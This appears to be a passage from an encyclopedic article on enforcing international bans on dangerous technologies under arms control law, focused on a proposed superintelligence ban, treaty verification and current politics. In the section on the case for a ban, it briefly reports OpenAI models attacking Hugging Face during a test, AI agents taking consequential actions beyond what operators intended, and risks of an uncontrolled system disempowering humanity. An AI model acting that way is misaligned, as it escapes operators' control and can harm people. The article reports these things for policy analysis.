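# Enforcing international bans on dangerous technologies under arms control law

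## Why a ban on a technology raises the question of enforcement

An international ban on a technology is an agreement between states not to develop, make or use it. Most such agreements cover weapons, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They are part of arms control, the practice by which states, including rivals, agree to limit weapons or the means of making them. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and some legislators have asked governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The drafters of any ban have to consider states that break it and states that never join, and there is no world police force to deal with either.

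### Consent, force and the missing police

A government that ratifies a treaty consents to be bound by it and owes the other parties what it requires, while a non-party owes them nothing under it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the standard code on the subject, sets out this rule. States can usually withdraw their consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), under which all but five of the parties forgo nuclear weapons, lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

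A country's police can arrest an offender who never agreed to the law, but nobody has that power over states. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to carry out its judgments. Enforcement therefore falls to other states, which can protest, cut off trade or, in narrow circumstances, use force.

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. Under Chapter VII, the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, can order sanctions or authorise military action once it finds a threat to the peace. Such a decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or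 with allies, if an armed attack occurs. Neither exception lists breach of a treaty as a ground for force. A state that builds a forbidden machine on its own territory has not yet attacked anyone, and lawyers disagree about how far the right of self-defence covers future attacks.

Verification means finding out whether states keep an agreement, through inspectors, satellites, sensors or informants. Enforcement is what states do to stop, reverse or punish a violation once they know about it. Either can fail while the other works. Verification was weak under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme, and Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors. In North Korea's case, enforcement failed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency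 (IAEA) found inconsistencies in its nuclear declarations in 1992, a decade before it announced its exit from the NPT, but other states did not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

Later bans took different approaches to inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends staff into chemical plants and oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles. A 1995 protocol forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people permanently and forbids states to transfer them, but it provides for no inspectors. None of these treaties comes with an armed force or authorises one party to attack another for breaking it.

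### The case for banning superintelligence

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence most fear losing control of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with present methods. An AI model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, not from code that programmers write line by line. Nobody can tell from those weights what goals the system has or how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Meanwhile, models keep getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. A system that surpassed humans at everything and had goals that left out human survival could disempower humanity deliberately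 or as a side effect. Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the British government's account to Parliament, described several cases in which AI agents "undertook consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had each reported such incidents. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). His figure is an informed guess rather than a measurement.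 The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of current systems, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

Inspectors need something to inspect to enforce a ban, and for AI the obvious candidate is hardware. Developers train the strongest models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The MIRI researchers set their limits in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because it roughly indicates how capable the model will be. The chips also have a narrow supply chain. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal notes that Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. Germ-weapons inspectors have nothing comparable to monitor, but this advantage of AI hardware may not last. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed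 limit allows stronger models each year.

If superintelligence is as dangerous as feared, a single violation of a ban on it would matter more than a violation of any earlier ban. A government that hides nerve gas can do terrible harm, but its neighbours can deter it, equip their troops against it and continue to observe the treaty among themselves. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the ban remained binding on the other members. A superintelligence outside human control would endanger every country, including the one that built it, and threats against that country's government would no longer help. Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, argues in PoliticsHome that no government could use such a system as its weapon, because the system itself would be the hostile party. Enforcement would therefore have to succeed before the system was built, using evidence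 about chips, buildings and intentions.

Countries that did not join a ban would matter for the same reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With an agreement between the United States and China but no worldwide enforcement, they think the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

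Many people reject the premise. An essay in Persuasion argues that intelligence is a loose bundle of competences with no single scale on which machines could overtake people, that self-improvement levels off as nearly all real processes do, and that a ban might deprive humanity of the tools to stop a pandemic or an asteroid. The second argument does not establish where self-improvement would level off, and a plateau far above human ability would not be reassuring. However, a ban would forgo beneficial uses of AI, as Scher and colleagues concede about their own agreement. Governments have tended to take a position in between. In a written answer from December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the British minister Kanishka Narayan said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but insisted on taking the possibility seriously.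 Much of the enforcement problem depends on this disagreement. If the doubters are right, a violator gains a commercial or military edge, which is serious but familiar, and states could respond at the slower pace of older treaties.

### Where the politics stand

The broadest call for a ban came in October 2025, in a one-sentence open statement. Scher and colleagues report that it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly backed it. Tens of thousands of people signed. According to a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, they included more than 800 prominent figures, among them the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, also names signatories from both ends of American politics: Steve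 Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement left open who would enforce the prohibition.

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the Commons. The bill, the work of Andrea Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would also create new criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

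The bill has poor prospects because it is a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law, and lacks government support. Ministers told Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that a ban was not the "right approach", although they were looking at narrower measures. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to get little further. That month a Commons select committee asked for something milder, an AI safety bill and an international convention, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

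In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called the bill "forthcoming", though some press reports treated it as already before Congress. The plan combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals who violate it, and would make it American policy to pursue international agreements and export controls against superintelligence anywhere. Like the British bill, this would be domestic law. Neither could bind a laboratory in a third country, so both direct their governments towards a treaty.

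The British government has cited the same gap as a reason for doing less at home. When peers asked for an emergency power to switch off a rogue model, a spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, LBC reported.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the United Nations on 21 September for oversight of frontier AI models, but not a ban. Advocates have written that 22 countries support it, but the official announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. The leaders want mandatory testing of new models and common standards. They also want to "explore creating an international institution" that could support verification and convene states when AI crosses certain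 capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Støre compared this body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal is not binding, and neither the United States nor China had signed it at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

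The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later, Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Their requests included international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

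Trump also announced a change in terminology that can mislead readers of American documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September reports an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so in Washington "super intelligence" now covers all AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, set up at their Washington summit that month is therefore about AI in general. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. On Iran they went further and agreed that it can never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

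Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is longer than the six months in the MIRI estimate, and a government that believes its lead is that long has less reason to trade it away.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist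 regulation" but added that "we have to watch it". Neither position amounts to support for a ban, and any ban without these two states would leave out most of the world's frontier AI development.

### The MIRI draft and three test cases

MIRI has published two versions of a model treaty on superintelligence. One accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The other is a November 2025 report by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The report version has fifteen articles and opens with a prohibition modelled on the first article of the NPT. The United States and China would lead, and would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Other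 states would join later. The draft caps training compute, requires monitoring of larger chip clusters and provides for Protective Actions, which range from trade restrictions to military strikes on superintelligence projects. MIRI defends Protective Actions by arguing that frightened governments might strike anyway, and that agreed alternatives and procedures would make war less likely. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

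Some campaigners want fewer international institutions but equally firm enforcement. Miotti rejects a global regulator in favour of "a coalition of strong countries" that ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it, through bilateral agreements backed by "credible deterrence". Whether a ban needs such a coalition, and whether its members would have to be ready to use force, depends largely on who violates it, as three test cases show.

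- **A small state that never joins the ban.** Suppose it invites AI companies to build data centres on its territory. It has broken no promise, because it made none, and the rule of consent is on its side. Its practical position is weak, since it has to buy its chips abroad and has little means of resisting pressure.

- **A party that cheats in secret.** This state did consent, so its project is plainly unlawful. The trouble is finding the project in time and convincing other governments that the evidence is good, perhaps without revealing how an intelligence service came by it.

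- **A nuclear-armed great power that openly leaves.** Detection is no problem here. But if the withdrawal clause allows the exit, the state may be acting within its rights, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any measure against itself. An attack on its data centres would risk nuclear war.

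## What makes a ban arms control

The best-known definition of arms control comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they applied the term to all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it breaks out, or lowers the political and economic cost of preparing for it. The parties need not trust each other, since two governments that expect to fight can both gain from a limit, provided each can see that the other keeps it. Daley's essay on monitoring AI, *Proving the Negative* (2026), notes that Schelling and Halperin saw arms control as an extension of military strategy. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once.

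A ban on superintelligence only partly fits the 1961 definition. Schelling and Halperin were concerned with war between the parties, whereas advocates of a ban mainly fear superintelligence itself. But a race to build it could also lead to war, if one side attacked its rival's data centres before the rival succeeded, and the race is very expensive.

### Arms control and its neighbours

Disarmament means getting rid of weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Arms control can cap arsenals without eliminating them. Non-proliferation keeps a weapon from those who do not yet have it and accepts unequal status between states, as the NPT does. Export controls need no agreement with the country they target, because a government forbids its own companies to sell there. Product safety regulation applies to manufacturers, who must show that a car, a drug or an AI model meets a standard.

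Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, are related to arms control but weaker. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that these measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi set up in September 2026 is one such measure.

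A worldwide ban on superintelligence would apply to the United States and China as much as to everyone else, so it would not be non-proliferation in the NPT's sense. It would not be disarmament either, since nobody has built a superintelligence. The closest precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had widely deployed them. The label still matters because non-proliferation, disarmament and arms control each have their own officials and habits.

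| Label | Usual negotiators | Secrecy | Where a case goes | Ordinary response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control and disarmament | Foreign and defence ministries | Parties bargain over what inspectors may see at military sites | The treaty's own council or commission, sometimes the Security Council | Demands for an explanation, suspension of the treaty, sanctions |
| Non-proliferation | Foreign ministries and nuclear agencies | States without the weapon open their sites; those with it mostly do not | The IAEA's board, then the Security Council | Sanctions, occasionally threats of force |
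| Export control | Trade ministries of supplier states | Licence files and intelligence stay closed | National licensing offices and courts | Refused licences, fines, prosecution |
| Product safety | Regulators, standards bodies and industry | Standards are public; companies protect trade secrets | National regulators and courts | Recalls, fines, withdrawal from sale |

The labels differ most on military work. The European Union's AI Act, a product safety law, exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A ban modelled on product safety law could leave out the laboratories where a government would be most likely to build a forbidden system. An arms control treaty can cover those laboratories, but defence ministries then take part in the talks and resist inspection of their sites.

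Officials also regard different responses as normal for arms control than for product regulation. A company that sells an unsafe product faces a recall, while governments have bombed suspected nuclear weapons sites. A chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists escalating responses to states that break AI rules, from loss of access to chips, through tariffs and embargoes, to military threats by a coalition. Calling a ban arms control does not change the law on force, however, because the UN Charter restricts force in the same way whether a treaty concerns a weapon or a product.

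### Whether superintelligence is a weapon

Arms control can cover more than weapons. States have used it to limit radars, uranium enrichment and nuclear test explosions. But the mandates of existing UN bodies refer to weapons, so whether a technology counts as a weapon affects which bodies could take up a ban on it.

The UN's standard definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from August 1948, when its Commission for Conventional Armaments had to separate its work from the Atomic Energy Commission's and so defined the weapons outside its own remit. The definition covered atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the others on the list. The General Assembly reaffirmed it in 1977. The Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, had used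 the looser phrase "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", as quoted by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about extinction, superintelligence easily meets the standard of destructive effect. Whether it counts as a "weapon" is less clear. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, defines a weapon as an object used to inflict injury or damage on enemy personnel or materiel. A superintelligence that a government directed against its enemies would be a weapon in this sense, but one that had escaped its makers would have no military user. The 1948 definition therefore fits a superintelligence under human control better than the uncontrolled one that most worries advocates of a ban.

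Even if superintelligence clearly met the definition of a weapon of mass destruction, it would not be illegal on that basis, because the definition contains no prohibition. A few treaties restrict weapons of mass destruction as a class. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans them from orbit and a 1971 treaty bans them from the seabed, but neither would apply to a data centre on land.

In a recurring resolution on new types of weapons of mass destruction, the United Nations General Assembly asks the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, to keep the subject under review and to recommend talks on any new type it identifies. The Conference therefore has a standing invitation to consider superintelligence. Israel, Ukraine and the United States voted against the 2020 version of the resolution in committee, and nobody abstained, according to a United Nations report. In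 2022 the Conference assigned new types of weapons of mass destruction to a subsidiary body under a Belarusian diplomat, according to documents collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), though only for that year's session. But the Conference works by consensus, and it has produced no treaty since it negotiated the nuclear test ban in the mid-1990s.

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, can act faster because it votes by majority, but it can only make recommendations. It has already begun to deal with AI, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a new text on the risks of integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, give arms control officials another reason to take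 an interest in AI: a laboratory's decision to release an advanced model can affect the danger from existing weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the model is itself a weapon.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

States already treat one use of AI, autonomous weapons, as arms. These weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments discuss them under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After more than ten years of discussion, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

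The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with those elements. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries also wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, and delegates argued over a few words until after four on the last morning.

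They settled on a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations a month earlier.

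That majority could not get its way in Geneva because the CCW requires consensus among its 128 parties. Some observers now suggest talks outside the convention. A separate treaty would avoid the objectors' veto, but the main producers of the weapons would probably not join it. Superintelligence has far fewer potential producers, so their absence would weaken a ban on it even more.

A ban on superintelligence has one advantage over a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies expect autonomous weapons to help them win, and keeping such weapons does not endanger a state's own survival. A government that believed it would lose control of a superintelligence would have much less reason to preserve the option of building one.

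### When inspections reveal too much

Rivals need a way to check each other as well as a shared interest in a limit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states engage in expensive arms races when they could in principle agree on the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors learn too much. A visit that confirms a base has no forbidden missiles can also show an enemy how to attack it.

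Their model has two states. One can invest secretly in arms. The other can offer concessions in return for restraint, or respond with something costly, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Suppose that the arming state admits no inspectors, so that its rival relies on spies and satellites. An agreement is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt. S is the total value the two sides save by avoiding the arms race or war. G is what the cheater gains from its new arms compared with what it would receive if caught and punished. k is the cost of cheating, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, multiplied by the chance of exposure, and the right side is the net temptation to cheat. The condition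 is easier to meet when detection improves and harder when the weapon is more valuable.

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But inspections also give its rival military information, and beyond a certain level of access, the rival would rather exploit that information than keep the agreement. A workable agreement needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

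The model implies, helpfully for advocates of a ban, that an agreement would be possible if inspections revealed compliance and nothing else. This would hold however great the temptation to cheat, even if the cheater could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see the violation at once and be no worse off than without a deal, since its rival would have armed anyway. This result concerns whether both sides would prefer an agreement and does not guarantee that they could stop a violation in time.

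Coe and Vaynman's historical cases support the argument. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made other governments suspicious and contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, whose construction spies could follow, but reached no such agreements on armies or air forces. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending easier inspection would have prevented.

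Applied to AI data centres, the model gives mixed results. Satellites can find large sites, and their power supply indicates their scale, but neither reveals what the chips are computing. Inspectors could learn more from chip inventories, network traffic and records of training runs, but Daley warns that they would also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. The temptation to cheat is enormous if a government expects a superintelligence to obey it, but disappears if it expects the system to destroy its maker.

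How easily inspectors can verify a ban also depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on assembling it into bombs. Inspectors can check production at a few large, slow plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to look for assembly. A limit on large training runs resembles the production ban, while a ban on research into better algorithms resembles the assembly ban because a small team can do that research almost anywhere.

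Rivals would still have to agree on how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

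Daley expects a similar problem with AI, and expects AI itself to make it worse. States restrict inspectors' access for fear of espionage, and the restrictions leave doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents use those doubts to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analytical software helps catch violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what leaves the site.

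### The arms control dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe trace the severity of this trade-off to the technology. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish its military from its civilian form, and how widely armies and the economy use it. If the two forms look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is everywhere, they pick up more secrets as they do so. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found a pattern:

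| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military form easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| **Military form hard to recognise** | Nuclear materials: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no treaties |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". American officials faced this problem in the late 1980s, when they believed that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would require on-site inspection but they would not accept the security risks. Nuclear energy is also hard to separate from nuclear weapons, yet states accepted inspectors because inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspections for industrial espionage, but they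 did not mention risks to their military forces.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because any signs of military purpose are hidden in software and AI is spreading through both militaries and economies. In a chapter of the Perry World House volume, they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They instead recommend "AI cartels", coalitions of leading states and companies that would set common standards for the use of AI in weapons.

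Vaynman and Volpe's argument is most persuasive against a treaty that permits civilian AI and restricts military AI. A ban on superintelligence would cover both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted computing, which is also difficult but depends on the amount and kind of computing. The historical data are also less decisive for AI than they appear. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only enhance other weapons, partly to avoid biasing the data towards their own theory. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they tested. Inspections could still expose secrets, however, especially in military data centres. Exempting those sites would protect the secrets but create an obvious loophole.

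Whether equipment could protect those secrets depends partly on engineering. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a prohibited Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI model is harmful. Measuring computation is easier. Another chapter of the Perry World House volume proposes that inspectors account for a country's chips until the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", is acceptably small.

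The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) argues that new tools could do this without exposing the secrets of states or companies. These predictions are reasonable, but states have yet to use the equipment against a determined rival. Daley notes that recent work has reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, which is still far from a working system.

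### Objections to treating AI as arms

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Arms control counts and caps objects, they argue, while AI is a general capability that depends on chips, energy and talent. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and phishing emails at noon, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. (Dodge and Hochberg credit Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with writing most of the section that contains this argument.)

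This objection works well against a treaty meant to sort the uses of existing models, but less well against a ban on building a particular kind of system. Nuclear physics is general knowledge too, and states control enriched uranium, not physics. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing. That policy assumes governments can track the same inputs a ban would limit.

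Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would cheat. They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. In their view, China would gain by slowing everyone else down because it is behind in AI models and hardware. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record in the Cold War, and conclude that there is essentially no chance of a treaty limiting advanced AI in autocratic states.

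The risk is real, but their examples show different problems. By their own account, the other parties to Versailles knew that Germany was violating it and lacked the will to act, so better inspections would not have helped. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is better evidence of successful concealment, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman accept that states will cheat when they can, and reply that sufficient monitoring makes trust unnecessary. Whether China would admit enough inspectors therefore matters more than whether its leaders are honest, and the same applies to the United States.

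AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies in both countries, without waiting for new verification technology. This would make cheating at a known company much harder, but it would also expose the secrets that Coe and Vaynman expect states to protect, and auditors could still miss an undeclared government laboratory.

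China can also evade controls that deny it chips. Dodge and Hochberg report an alleged scheme to divert restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore, and say that Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that the West's hold on key inputs will last another five to ten years. Without an agreement, the United States would have to detect evasion without Chinese cooperation, and the evasion would not violate any Chinese commitment. China's interest in slowing the leader is compatible with sincere support for a ban, since a state that is behind may want one because it expects to lose the race. The leader may be harder to persuade. Daley makes this point about monitoring, arguing that a state that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little incentive to give its rival warning.

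Trager (2026), writing in Foreign Affairs, sees little hope at present that China and the United States will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes a more modest institution, an international standards body that governments could establish in months through a summit declaration. It would set safety standards for states to put into their own laws, certify the states that met them and list those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with states that qualified. The standards could require, for example, that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision and that humans can stop the process.

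Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It puts countries with poor laws or weak regulators on public lists rather than sending inspectors into banks. Banks then often stop doing business in blacklisted countries. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. An AI body could draw similar influence from the narrow supply chain for AI chips, which also depends on South Korean memory.

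Such a body would be useful against a small state that never joins a ban and depends on imported chips, but less useful against a party that cheats in secret. Reading a country's laws shows whether its rules are adequate, but not whether a state laboratory obeys them. Trager would add data from the companies that supply computing power, which would help only if those companies knew what their customers were doing and reported it honestly. He thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did, and he presents the body as a foundation for further measures. It could operate while states negotiated a ban, but it would not prohibit superintelligence unless its members wrote a prohibition into the standards.

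## What exactly is prohibited, and what counts as a violation

Writing a rule against superintelligence is harder than agreeing that it should be illegal. Before governments can punish a violator, they need a trigger, meaning a fact that even unfriendly governments will accept as showing a breach. A numerical limit helps, but governments can still disagree about whether someone has exceeded it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. For much of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, while many seismologists thought the United States was misreading its instruments.

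Drafters can define a prohibition by purpose, banning a technology when its owner means to do harm with it; by outcome, banning any product with certain abilities; or by precursor, limiting the materials and activities that lead to the product. Most working treaties mix these approaches.

### Purpose: the rule for germs and poisons

The biological and chemical weapons conventions both define what they prohibit by its purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention may not make or keep germs or toxins of types or in quantities that peaceful work cannot justify. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends a permitted use and holds an amount that fits that use. The criterion therefore covers substances that nobody has invented yet. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury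 in 2018, it was not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, which serve mainly to guide inspections, but the attack still violated the ban.

Researchers may lawfully grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb, even if they use the same strain and the same fermenters. Inspectors cannot see intentions, so they look for amounts that the stated purpose does not explain. In the 1990s UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

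The same reasoning would help with a large data centre whose owner says it forecasts the weather. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast forecasting model on 32 chips in about four weeks, so weather forecasting would not adequately explain why an owner needs 100,000 AI chips.

Purpose is a poor test for superintelligence itself, however. A developer could truthfully declare that it wants to cure diseases, then accidentally train a system much more powerful than planned. Advocates of a ban fear exactly this kind of accident, but it would not violate a rule about purpose. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design the vaccine against it. A rule about purpose would permit the vaccine and forbid the virus, but whoever owns the system can make either.

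### Outcome: banning superintelligence as such

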